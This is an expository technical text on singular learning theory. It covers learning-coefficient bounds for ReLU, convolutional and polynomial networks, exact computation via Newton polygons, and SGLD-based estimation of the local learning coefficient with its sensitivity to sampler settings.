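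A unit with a bias can depart further from the theory. Let the model be y = a·(bx + c)₊ + noise, with x between −1 and 1 and a true function of zero. If c < −|b|, the unit outputs zero for every input, and practitioners call it dead. When b and c range from −1 to 1, a quarter of all pairs (b, c) give a dead unit, and the loss is zero for all of those pairs. An analytic loss that is zero on an open region is zero everywhere, so no analytic model can behave like this. The volume V(ε) does not shrink to zero as ε does, so λ = 0, whereas λ is always positive in the analytic theory.

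*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for a fixed data set, the parameter space of a ReLU network splits into finitely many open regions, and the output is analytic within each. The borders between the regions have zero volume, but they still matter because the best parameters may lie on a border, and λ depends on the volume near those parameters.

Kurumadani's bound uses the Taylor orders of the activation, so it excludes ReLU. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) gives a bound for wide tanh networks, which also excludes ReLU. With 100 inputs, 10,000 tanh units, 100 outputs and a true function of zero, that bound is about 13,737, while half the parameter count is one million. If ReLU units with biases replace the tanh units and the inputs are bounded, λ is 0, because all the units can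 be dead.

### The scaling symmetry

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Each unit therefore has a flat direction that a tanh unit lacks. When Furman and Lau varied α over eight orders of magnitude, their estimate of the local learning coefficient stayed the same within statistical error, provided the sampler adapted its step size to each parameter.

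The rescaling symmetry of ReLU units alone lowers λ very little. A network with 784 inputs, 100 ReLU units, 10 outputs and biases has 79,510 parameters. One flat direction per hidden unit reduces the upper bound on λ from 39,755 to 39,705. Spare hidden units can lower λ much further.

### Aoyagi's formula for one hidden layer

Aoyagi considers the model y = A·(Bx + c)₊ + Gaussian noise, where c contains the biases of the hidden units. The truth is a network of this form with parameters w*, and the prior is positive at w*. The calculation reduces the ReLU network to several linear ones:

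1. Remove every hidden unit that outputs zero on all inputs, both at w* and for all nearby parameters.
2. Divide the input space into regions according to which of the remaining units are active. Within a region the network is linear, and the bias acts as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1.
3. In each region, replace the squared error by the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients of the linear map. Comparing the regions separates the contributions of different groups of hidden units.
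4. Add the learning coefficients of the groups, which have no parameters in common.

The result is

λ = Σ λ_lin(Mᵢ, Hᵢ, N + 1, rᵢ),

where λ_lin is the formula for a linear network with two weight matrices. Group i has Hᵢ hidden units, Mᵢ outputs and a true linear map of rank rᵢ, and N is the number of inputs. The multiplicity is 1 plus the sum of mᵢ − 1 over the groups.

Aoyagi's example has two inputs that are never negative and the true function

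(x₁ + x₂ − 2)₊ + (−x₁ − x₂ − 1)₊.

The second unit is dead, which leaves one group with one unit, one output and rank 1. The formula gives λ = 1·(1 + 3 − 1)/2 = 3/2, while half the network's parameter count is 4. The remaining unit has two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. The scaling symmetry makes one of these four parameters redundant, which leaves three effective parameters and confirms λ = 3/2.

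The theorem does not specify how to form the groups, and step 3 treats the borders between regions as fixed, although they move when the weights change. This matters in a smaller example, where a network with two hidden units and one input between −1 and 1 learns the function (x)₊. Half its parameter count is 3. The first unit reproduces the function, alone or together with the second.

| Second unit | Local coefficient |
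|---|---|
| dead | 1 |
| switches on at the same input as the first and shares its task | 4/3 |
| switches on elsewhere, with outgoing weight 0 | 3/2 |

Aoyagi's formula gives the correct values in the first and last rows. In the middle row, it gives 1 if the two units form one group and 2 if they form two, but the correct value is 4/3. Matching the total slope and the total intercept to the truth contributes 1/2 each. With both matched, if the two thresholds move apart by a distance t, the output is wrong only between them. The error is about t over a stretch of length about t, so the loss grows like |t|³ and contributes 1/3. An analytic loss with a single parameter can't contribute 1/3, because it starts with an even power at its minimum. The formula therefore needs at least the extra condition that no two units switch on at the same border.

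### Deep networks with spare layers

An upper bound on the free energy needs neither a resolution of singularities nor an analytic loss. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, assume that a ReLU network with d* parameters generates the data. The learner's network has the same inputs and outputs, at least as many layers, and hidden layers at least as wide as the corresponding true ones. Any additional layer must be at least as wide as the last hidden layer of the true network. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the expected free energy is at most

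n·S + (d*/2)·log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the true distribution and C does not depend on n. The learner's own parameter count is absent from the logarithmic term.

The proof finds a large enough set of parameters with a loss of order 1/n:

1. Restricting the marginal likelihood to a subset of parameters can only make it smaller. If the loss on the subset is at most a constant divided by n, the prior volume of the subset gives an upper bound on the free energy.
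2. Some of the learner's units copy the true network. Their d* weights and biases must be within about 1/√n of the true values, which makes the volume proportional to n^(−d*/2).
3. The spare units in a layer have negative incoming weights and negative biases. They receive only nonnegative signals from the ReLU layer before, so they output zero. Their weights can vary over a range that does not depend on n.
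4. A spare layer has weights close to the identity matrix and positive biases, so its copied units stay active and act linearly. The last layer undoes the resulting linear map. Again, the weights of the spare layer can vary over a fixed range.

Only step 2 makes the volume shrink as n grows, so only the true network's parameters enter the logarithmic term.

For example, suppose the learner has 784 inputs, five hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs, and the true network has a single hidden layer of five units. The bound is then 1,992.5, compared with 59,955 for half the learner's parameter count. If the inputs are unbounded and take both signs, step 3 fails in the first hidden layer because negative weights no longer guarantee that a unit is dead. The weights from that layer's 95 spare units to the 10 units that copy the true outputs must then be close to zero, which adds 475 to the bound.

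The bound is not exact because it does not account for the scaling symmetry of the true units. For Aoyagi's example, the same argument gives half of four parameters, or 2, instead of 3/2.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a new image, called a channel. A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, study classifiers with 3 × 3 filters and ReLU, followed by an average over all image positions and by fully connected layers. The truth is again a smaller network of the same kind, with d* parameters. Their bounds on λ are:

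- with skip connections, d*/2;
- without skip connections, d*/2 plus (9H + 1)·H/2 for every spare convolutional layer, where H is the number of filters in the true network's last convolutional layer.

With a skip connection, a spare layer can output zero while the signal passes around it, so none of the layer's weights has to be accurate. Without a skip connection, the layer itself must pass on the image. The proof gives each filter a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, accurate to about 1/√n, because later layers cannot in general undo a blurring of the image. The proof's count of accurate weights is somewhat too high. The centre weights and the biases only mix the channels and shift them by constants, which the fully connected layers can undo, so 8H² accurate weights would suffice.

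In an experiment with 4 × 4 images and two classes, the true network had 26 parameters and two filters, and the fitted networks had four filters per layer. Nagayasu and Watanabe sampled from the posterior with Langevin dynamics, which takes noisy gradient steps, and averaged the test error over ten runs. The layer counts include the input.

| Convolutional layers | Skip connections | Half the parameters | Bound on λ | Measured error × n (standard error) |
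|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 25 | 13 | 16.0 (1.9) |
| 3 | no | 99 | 32 | 10.0 (0.9) |
| 4 | no | 173 | 51 | 58.4 (2.3) |
| 3 | yes | 99 | 13 | 11.4 (2.3) |
| 4 | yes | 173 | 13 | 15.6 (1.2) |

All five errors are far below those of a regular model of the same size, but three exceed the theoretical bound, one by more than three standard errors. Nagayasu and Watanabe suspect that the sampler had not converged in the larger networks.

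The proof works if the network adds the earlier signal after the ReLU, but the paper's formula for the skip connection adds it before. With a single layer inside each skip connection, as in the experiment, adding the signal before the ReLU has the same effect as increasing certain centre weights by 1. The networks with and without skip connections are then the same model in shifted coordinates, with the same λ. The shift also barely changes the prior, which had a standard deviation of 100 for each weight. Unless the experiment departed from the formula, only the sampling can explain why one four-layer network scored 58.4 and the other 15.6. With two or more layers inside each skip connection, the theorem still holds after a small repair to the proof, in which positive biases keep the ReLU active and the fully connected layers subtract them.

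### How far the bounds reach

The redundant layers add to the constant C, though not to the logarithmic term. In the experiment, a spare layer has 148 parameters, and the proof requires all of them to be negative. A prior symmetric around zero gives this a probability of 2^(−148), which adds at least 148·log 2 ≈ 103 to C. At n = 1,000, the logarithmic term, 13·log n, is about 90. There may be less restrictive ways to make a layer output zero, but the theorem does not rule out a large penalty for spare layers at realistic sample sizes.

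A small ReLU network does not generate real photographs, but Nagayasu and Watanabe point out that their inequality still holds if some small network approximates the true distribution with a Kullback–Leibler divergence much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of observations. If the divergence is 0.001, this condition fails at around 1,000 observations. A larger approximating network may reduce the divergence, but it has a larger d*.

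Even for a realisable truth, bounding the Bayes error by d*/(2n) requires the error to have an expansion of the form λ/n, which the theorem does not prove for ReLU networks. Without this assumption, the free energy bound still implies that the expected errors over all sample sizes from 0 to n − 1 sum to at most (d*/2)·log n + C.

The bounds also do not apply to the point that training reaches. They rely on one favourable region of parameter space, where spare units are dead and spare layers are linear or output zero. Gradient descent may stop elsewhere, where the local coefficient can be different even if the function is the same. In the two-unit example, a single function has local coefficients from 1 to 3/2. The bounds therefore cannot be used to check estimates made around a trained classifier such as ResNet18.

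No comparable bound appears to exist for transformers, the networks behind current language models. GELU and the softmax inside attention are both analytic, so a lack of analyticity is not always the obstacle. But GELU is zero only at a single point, so a spare GELU unit cannot be dead over a whole region of parameter space, as a ReLU unit can. Its outgoing weights would generally have to be close to zero to make it harmless, and a bound of this kind would have to count them. Aoyagi treats a softmax at the output of a network, where only the differences between the outputs affect the probabilities, but that result does not cover the softmax inside attention.

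## Small polynomial networks and the limits of exact computation

A computer can in principle calculate the learning coefficient λ of any model whose loss behaves like a polynomial. But the only fully general method, resolution of singularities, is infeasible for models with more than a few parameters. For models with two parameters, an algorithm from August 2026 finds exact values without resolving singularities.

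### The cost of resolving singularities

Mathematicians have turned Hironaka's theorem into an algorithm. To resolve a polynomial in m variables, the algorithm first solves a related problem in m − 1 variables, usually with polynomials of higher degree. The solution determines a blow-up, which creates several coordinate pieces, and the algorithm continues in each of them.

*Effective Hironaka resolution and its Complexity* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2012) bounds the complexity of resolving singularities using a scale of growth rates called Grzegorczyk classes. Roughly, a function in class E^l needs at most l nested loops. E² contains the polynomials, and E³ contains exponentials and fixed stacks of them, such as 2^(2^n). E⁴ contains towers of exponentials whose height grows with n. For m variables the bound lies in E^(m+3), so each additional parameter moves it up a class. This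 is only an upper bound, and particular polynomials may be much easier. But *Effective resolution of singularities* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the number of variables contributes far more to the complexity estimates than the degree does.

Existing computer algebra software can also calculate the complex counterpart of λ, which is minus the largest root of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues explain that in the real case −λ is still a root, but not always the largest, and they know of no way to tell which root it is. For the regular loss w₁² + w₂² + w₃², for example, the roots are −1 and −3/2, and λ is 3/2.

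### The Newton polyhedron

A much cheaper method uses only the exponents of the loss near a minimum at the origin:

1. Plot each term as a point whose coordinates are its exponents. The term w₁²w₂⁴ becomes the point (2, 4).
2. Add all points that are at least as large in every coordinate, and fill in the convex hull. The result is the Newton polyhedron, or Newton polygon if there are two parameters.
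3. Follow the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, from the origin until it meets the polyhedron at (δ, …, δ).
4. The estimate of λ is 1/δ.

For w₁²w₂⁴, the polygon has a single corner at (2, 4). The diagonal enters it at (4, 4), which gives the correct value, λ = 1/4. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², the polygon has an edge from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The diagonal crosses it at (1, 1), so λ = 1.

The volume law explains the rule. If each weight wᵢ has size at most ε^(aᵢ), the weights lie in a box with volume proportional to ε^(a₁ + a₂ + …). Each term of the loss is at most ε in this box if the aᵢ satisfy one linear inequality for that term. The largest box that meets all these inequalities has the smallest sum a₁ + a₂ + …, which is 1/δ. Linear programming can find this sum even when there are many parameters.

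Since the near-optimal set contains the box, up to a constant factor in ε, 1/δ is always an upper bound on λ. This bound is too high if large terms cancel and make the loss small in a substantial region outside such boxes. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, gives a condition, nondegeneracy, that rules out harmful cancellation. A loss whose minimum is zero is nondegenerate if the terms on each bounded face of the polyhedron never sum to zero when all the weights are nonzero. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) calculates the threshold under this condition for a broad class of functions. A sum of squared monomials always satisfies the condition because its terms cannot cancel.

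The Newton polyhedron estimate of the learning coefficient λ depends on the coordinates, although λ does not. For Watanabe's three-weight network with the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, the estimate is 1. Substituting c′ = ab + c removes the cancellation between ab and c, and the estimate becomes 3/4, the exact value of λ.

Matrix products are harder to repair. *Measuring Dead Directions* applies the method to deep linear networks with a true map of zero:

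| Layer widths | Half the parameters | Newton polyhedron | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4, 2, 4 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

In the first network, each entry of the product is a sum such as a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. The polyhedron treats the two terms separately, so the way to make the product small with the fewest small entries is to shrink all four entries of one matrix, which gives 4/2 = 2. This leaves out the larger region where both matrices have rank 1 and the terms cancel. In the last network, the way with the fewest small entries is to shrink the four entries of the middle matrix, and cancellation does not give a larger region.

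The error can be much larger in wide networks. With layers of 20, 128, 128 and 20 units and a true map of zero, the polyhedron gives a learning coefficient of 1,280, while Aoyagi's formula gives 200. Half the parameter count is 10,752.

### An exact algorithm for two parameters

With two parameters, a suitable change of coordinates always removes the harmful cancellation. Varchenko described such a change in 1976. Paemurru's *Reading the log canonical threshold of a plane curve singularity* (2024) gives a weaker condition on the coordinates that suffices for the polygon to be exact. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an algorithm that always stops, unlike the earlier procedures, which they say can run forever on some polynomials.

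Its input is a polynomial f(x, y) with rational coefficients that is zero at the origin, and its output is the exact local coefficient there. The loss itself need not be a polynomial, as long as it lies between two constant multiples of one. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw the Newton polygon and find δ. If the diagonal enters at a corner or on an unbounded edge, return 1/δ.
2. Otherwise, factor the terms on the edge that the diagonal crosses. A factor y − b·x^p represents a curve on which these terms cancel. Its power is the multiplicity of the curve.
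3. If no multiplicity exceeds δ, return 1/δ.
4. If one does, replace y by y + b·x^p, which straightens the curve to first approximation, and go back to step 1. In some cases x and y exchange roles.
5. If the shifts reach a limit calculated from the degrees of f and a multiplicity still exceeds δ, return 1 divided by that multiplicity.

Step 3 still works with some cancellation. The terms of (y² − x⁴)² cancel on the two curves y = x² and y = −x², each with multiplicity 2. The diagonal meets the polygon at δ = 8/3, which is greater than the multiplicity, so λ = 3/8 is exact even though the loss does not satisfy the nondegeneracy condition.

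A multiplicity above δ is more than half the total on its edge, so there is never more than one curve to straighten. The coefficient b of this curve is rational, because an irrational root would have a conjugate of equal multiplicity, and two roots can't both have more than half the total. The algorithm can therefore work with exact fractions throughout, and the calculation stays small.

Step 5 handles curves that would need infinitely many shifts. The loss (y − xy − x)² is zero on the curve y = x + x² + x³ + … . Each shift removes one term of this series, and the estimates 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8, … approach 1/2 without reaching it. The algorithm stops after five shifts and returns the exact value, 1/2. The five-shift limit comes from a bound on how many terms two different curves in the zero set can share.

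If f has degree d_x in x and d_y in y, the algorithm needs at most (d_y + ½)·d_x shifts, rounded up to a whole number. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of arithmetic operations grows at most like d_x²·d_y⁴, so doubling both degrees multiplies this bound by about 64. Varchenko's procedure does not readily extend to three or more parameters, where the zero set can contain surfaces and curves that meet in complicated ways.

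### Polynomial networks with repeated weights

A polynomial network uses a power t^s as its activation, so its output is a polynomial in the inputs and the weights. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues test the algorithm on networks with two inputs, two outputs and two parameters. Every layer uses the same matrix W, with first row (w₁ + w₂, w₁²) and second row (w₁², w₂²). The true function is zero, and the minimum they study is w₁ = w₂ = 0.

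With a single layer there is no activation. The loss behaves like the sum of the squared entries of W,

(w₁ + w₂)² + 2w₁⁴ + w₂⁴.

The diagonal crosses the edge from (2, 0) to (0, 2) at δ = 1, so the first estimate is 1, as for a regular model. But the terms on this edge form the square (w₁ + w₂)², which is zero on the line w₂ = −w₁ with multiplicity 2. Since 2 is greater than δ, the algorithm replaces w₂ by w₂ − w₁, and the loss becomes

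w₂² + 2w₁⁴ + (w₂ − w₁)⁴.

The new edge runs from (0, 2) to (4, 0), and its terms form the polynomial w₂² + 3w₁⁴. This polynomial has no repeated factor, and the diagonal crosses the edge at δ = 4/3, so λ = 3/4.

For deeper networks, the algorithm finds much smaller values. A dash marks a calculation that did not finish within an hour.

| Activation | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
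|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t² | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/28 | 1/20 | 3/124 |
| t³ | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/52 | 3/160 | – |
| t⁴ | 3/4 | 3/20 | 1/28 | – | – |

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues observe that all these values fit the formula

λ = 3/(4G), with G = 1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1),

where L is the number of layers. A scaling argument shows that the formula holds for every L and s. Let w₁ have size t and w₁ + w₂ have size t², for small t. All four entries of W then have a size of at most about t². The output is about t² after one layer, t^(2+2s) after two, and t^(2G) after L. The loss is the square of the output, t^(4G), and the region of such weights has an area of about t³. Setting t^(4G) = ε gives an area of ε^(3/(4G)). The exponent cannot be lower, because the leading terms of the output cancel completely only if both w₁ and w₁ + w₂ are zero.

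The coefficient falls towards zero because the layers share their weights. In a chain of separate weights, one small weight is enough to make the output small, so λ stays at 1/2. With repeated weights, all the layers shrink the signal together. The low values also depend on the true function being zero. In the one-layer network, λ = 1 for any other true function that the model can represent.

These examples all have the same number of parameters, but the degree of the loss varies. For the five-layer network with activation t², the degree is 124 and the calculation took 220 seconds, including 154 seconds to expand the polynomial. For the four-layer network with activation t³, the degree is 160 and the calculation took about 20 minutes.

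### Larger networks without spare units

Exact values are known for some much larger polynomial networks if the true function needs every hidden unit. Like ReLU networks, polynomial networks have one rescaling symmetry for each hidden unit. Let e be the number of parameters minus the number of these symmetries. Graziani (2026) proves in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* that λ = e/2 and m = 1 if, at every parameter setting that reproduces the true function, small changes in the weights change the function in e independent directions. If one of these settings has only r < e such directions, then λ ≤ (e + r)/4, provided that the setting lies in the interior of the parameter space and no part of the architecture has degenerated.

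The first condition holds for networks with one hidden layer, activation t³ or a higher power, and layer widths that do not increase from input to output, provided the truth is outside the limits of what degenerate versions of the network can compute. Such a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, 10 outputs and no biases has 79,400 weights and 100 rescaling symmetries, so its coefficient for such a truth is exactly (79,400 − 100)/2 = 39,650.

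For deeper networks, Graziani relies on a theorem from *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026). By this theorem, if the activation degree is high enough, the number of independent directions drops exactly where a hidden unit is inactive or has incoming weights proportional to another unit's. With layers no wider than 10, the theorem requires a degree above 810 for one hidden layer and above 72,900 for two, far beyond any practical activation.

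Graziani focuses mainly on exceptional singularities, points where the set of functions that a network can compute is singular even though the network has no spare units. Where the set merely crosses itself, the weights near any one solution produce only one of the crossing branches, so λ stays at e/2. For example, λ is exactly 4 at one such point with e = 8. At a cusp, the number of independent directions and λ both drop.

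Spare units remain the difficult case. If the true function is zero, even the one-unit network y = b·a^s·x^s has λ = 1/(2s) instead of e/2 = 1/2.

### Exact values as a test for estimators

Whether a learning coefficient can be computed exactly depends more on the model's structure than on its number of parameters. Aoyagi's formula covers deep linear networks with 100 million parameters, but no practical general algorithm exists for polynomial losses with even three parameters. For a standard network, the loss would first have to be replaced with an equivalent polynomial, and nobody has a general way to do that.

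Exact values for small networks are still useful for testing the samplers used on larger ones. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran one such sampler on their polynomial networks, using a single choice of settings. It returned 0.677 instead of 0.75 for one layer, and 0.006 instead of 0.024 for five layers with activation t². Without the exact values, the second estimate would look like a plausible small coefficient. Other settings might do better, and researchers can use the exact values to compare settings by their error.

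Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also propose freezing all but two weights of a larger network and calculating the exact coefficient for those two. Researchers could use the result to check estimates for selected groups of weights, if the restricted loss has an equivalent polynomial. The result would not give the whole network's coefficient. In a regular model with a million parameters, for example, any two weights have a coefficient of 1, while the whole model has a coefficient of 500,000.

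## How the coefficient is estimated by sampling

No formula gives the learning coefficient of a standard image classifier or language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They let the weights wander at random near the parameters w* of a trained network and measure how far the loss rises on average. The estimated local learning coefficient is

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*) ),

where n is the number of data points, Lₙ is the loss on them, E is the average over the sampled parameters, and β is the inverse temperature, usually 1/log n. Lau and colleagues built this estimator from a criterion that Watanabe had designed for choosing between models.

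### From the free energy to an average loss

The free energy F is approximately n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n, where w₀ is a best parameter. Subtracting n·Lₙ(w₀) and dividing by log n would give λ for large n. But F is the negative logarithm of an integral over all parameters, and nobody can compute that integral for a large network. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) replaces F with an average loss, which a sampler can estimate.

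The derivation uses the tempered posterior, whose density is proportional to exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w))·φ(w). Let F(β) be the negative logarithm of the integral of this expression.

1. At β = 0 only the prior remains. It integrates to 1, so F(0) = 0. At β = 1, F(1) is the free energy.
2. Differentiating F(β) gives the average of n·Lₙ(w) under the tempered posterior. The free energy is therefore the mean of this average loss over all β from 0 to 1.
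3. The average loss falls as β rises, because the data then pull the sampler more strongly towards good parameters. Exactly one β between 0 and 1 therefore makes the average loss equal to the free energy.
4. Watanabe proved that this β approaches 1/log n as n grows, whatever the model.

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the average of n·Lₙ(w) over the posterior at inverse temperature β = 1/log n. It approximates the free energy F, which for large n is roughly n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n, where w₀ is the optimal parameter. Substituting WBIC for F and the trained parameter w* for w₀, then solving for λ, gives the estimate λ̂ = (WBIC − n·Lₙ(w*)) / log n.

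### Why the temperature is 1/log n

By the volume law, if m = 1, the volume of parameters with excess loss up to K is proportional to K^λ, so the density of parameters at excess loss K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The tempered posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβK). If s = nβK, the density of s is proportional to s^(λ−1)·e^(−s), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ. The average excess loss is therefore λ/(nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives λ.

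The average total loss is therefore n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ/β. It equals the free energy, n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n, when β = 1/log n. Since λ cancels, the same temperature works for every model. A multiplicity m above 1 lowers the estimate by an amount that shrinks slowly as nβ grows. For the loss w₁²w₂² on the square, where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the expected estimate at nβ = 1,000 is 0.39.

This calculation uses the population loss, but the sampler uses the loss on n data points, which introduces an error that grows with β. By Watanabe's formula for the Gibbs training error, the expected value of λ̂ is about λ − βν when the loss is measured relative to its value at w₀, where ν is the singular fluctuation. In a regular model ν = λ, so the expected estimate is zero at β = 1. With β = 1/log n and a million data points, β is 0.072, so the estimate for a regular model is about 7 per cent too low.

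A very small β causes the opposite problem, because the sampler then samples at losses too high for the volume law to hold. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves that any choice of β yields λ in the limit if β goes to zero, nβ goes to infinity, and the sampling stays inside a small fixed neighbourhood of the minimum. Choices other than β = 1/log n can therefore yield λ, but 1/log n is the one at which the average loss also estimates the free energy.

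Convergence can be very slow. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) restates Watanabe's expansion of WBIC, in which the random error in the estimate may shrink only as fast as 1/√(log n), where n is the number of data points. At that rate, halving the error obtained with a thousand data points would require a trillion data points.

### A soft neighbourhood

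Sampling from the whole posterior would give the global coefficient. A local coefficient needs samples from a small ball around w*, but a hard boundary makes sampling more difficult. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian pull towards w*, so that the sampler's target density is proportional to

exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ).

The localisation strength γ determines how widely the samples spread. In a direction where the loss is flat, their standard deviation is 1/√γ.

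Nobody has proved that this substitution preserves the local learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues argue that Watanabe's proof extends to the localised WBIC and the localised free energy, which therefore have the same coefficient of log n. They conjecture that this coefficient is the true local learning coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the conditions and the proof to later work.

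Some condition is necessary because a Gaussian is positive everywhere. If γ stays fixed while nβ grows, distant regions eventually count as much as they would without the Gaussian's pull. Elliott and colleagues accordingly find that the estimator's limit does not depend on the Gaussian's width.

For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has a true local coefficient of 1/2 at the minimum (0, 1/2) and 1/4 at the origin. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a perfect sampler started at (0, 1/2) would return 0.23, because the pull is too weak to keep it away from the larger low-loss region around w₂ = 0. Strengthening the pull at this nβ raises the estimate only to 0.28 for γ = 20 and 0.25 for γ = 100. The stronger pull keeps the sampler closer to (0, 1/2), but it also restricts movement in w₁, the direction that the estimate is supposed to measure. The estimate comes close to 0.50 only when nβ is also much larger,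 for example a million with γ = 100.

### The algorithm

Traditional samplers compute the gradient of the loss on the whole data set at every step, which takes too much computation for large networks. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. SGLD estimates the gradient from a small batch of data and adds random noise to each step. The gradient moves the weights towards lower loss, and the noise spreads them out. If the steps are small, the points visited approximately follow the target density.

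1. Choose w*, set β = 1/log n, and choose the localisation strength γ, the step size ε, the batch size and the number of steps. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a batch of data and compute its average loss and the gradient g of that loss at w. Record the loss.
3. Replace w by w − (ε/2)·[nβ·g + γ·(w − w*)] + noise, where the noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with variance ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Discard the early part of the run, called the burn-in, during which the loss is still rising from its starting value.
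5. Average the remaining recorded losses, subtract the loss of w* on the full data set, and multiply by nβ.

Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Recording the batch loss takes no extra computation, because it is already computed for the gradient, but it makes the average noisier than recording the loss on the full dataset would. Suppose that nβ = 1,000, each batch has 1,000 examples, and the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 independent batches, the batch noise alone gives λ̂ a standard error of about 1. Researchers usually run several chains and average the results.

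Furman and Lau note that using batches loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. They compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses full gradients and corrects numerical errors by accepting or rejecting each step. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, and data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two methods gave almost identical estimates. SGLD was much faster on the larger data sets. The agreement suggests that batch noise added little error here, but the comparison would not reveal errors common to both methods, such as those from the temperature or the pull.

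### What finite settings hide

For a quadratic loss, one can calculate exactly what a perfect sampler would return. Let the loss in one direction be ½hu², where h is the curvature and u the distance from the minimum. The target density is then Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the average excess loss is ½h/(nβh + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

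Any direction with positive curvature h contributes 1/2 to the true coefficient, however small h is. The estimated contribution is close to 1/2 only if h is much larger than γ/(nβ), which is 0.001 for nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1.

The next table compares three quadratic losses with u⁴, whose true coefficient is 1/4.

| Loss in one direction | True λ | nβ = 1,000, γ = 1 | nβ = 10,000, γ = 1 | nβ = 1,000, γ = 200 |
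|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u² (h = 1) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| h = 0.001 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| h = 0.00001 | 1/2 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00002 |
| u⁴ | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

At nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the quadratic direction with h = 0.001 and the quartic direction both contribute 0.25 to the estimate, so they can't be distinguished from the estimate alone, although their true coefficients differ by a factor of two. Raising nβ to 10,000 separates their contributions. The direction with h = 0.00001 looks flat at both values of nβ, although it contributes as much to the true λ as the steepest direction. A regular model with a million parameters, all with this curvature, has λ = 500,000, but its estimate at nβ = 1,000 would be about 5,000.

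The estimate also depends on the units of the parameters, although λ does not. For example, measuring u in units of 10, so that u = 10v, changes a curvature of 0.001 to 0.1. With the same γ, the direction's contribution to the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.495.

Because of such uncertainties, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between related networks rather than treating them as absolute values. Using the same settings for each network removes some of the error, but a change in curvature can still look like a change in λ. For example, if training raises the curvature of a thousand directions from 0.00001 to 0.001, the estimate at nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1 rises by about 245, although the true coefficient stays the same.

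An estimate made at finite nβ can still be informative about learning from a finite amount of data. The loss w⁴ + 0.001·w² behaves like w⁴ until n is very large, so the estimate at nβ = 1,000 is about 0.25. This value describes the model's behaviour at moderate n better than the true coefficient, 1/2, does.

### Step size and chain length

Lau and colleagues consider the step size ε the most important setting. In the quadratic case, steps of size ε with exact gradients inflate the variance of the samples, and with it the estimate, by the factor

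1 / (1 − ε·(nβh + γ)/4).

With nβh = 1,000 and γ = 1, a step size of 0.0001 makes the estimate 2.6 per cent too high. At 0.004, the sampler overshoots further with each step and diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole network, unless the sampler adapts the step to each parameter.

Batch noise inflates the estimate further. If the gradients of individual examples have variance S and each batch has b examples, the noise multiplies the estimate by a further 1 + ε·(nβ)²·S/(4b). For the same settings with S = 1 and b = 100, this adds 25 per cent, about ten times the error from the step size alone. Smaller steps or larger batches reduce this error.

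Small steps require long chains. The sampler starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero. The excess loss from a direction of curvature h then takes about 1/(ε·(nβh + γ)) steps to reach 63 per cent of its final average. With ε = 0.0001, nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, this takes 10 steps if h = 1 but 5,000 steps if h = 0.001. Too short a chain therefore underestimates the contribution of the gently curved directions. Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the chain until the recorded loss is flat, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

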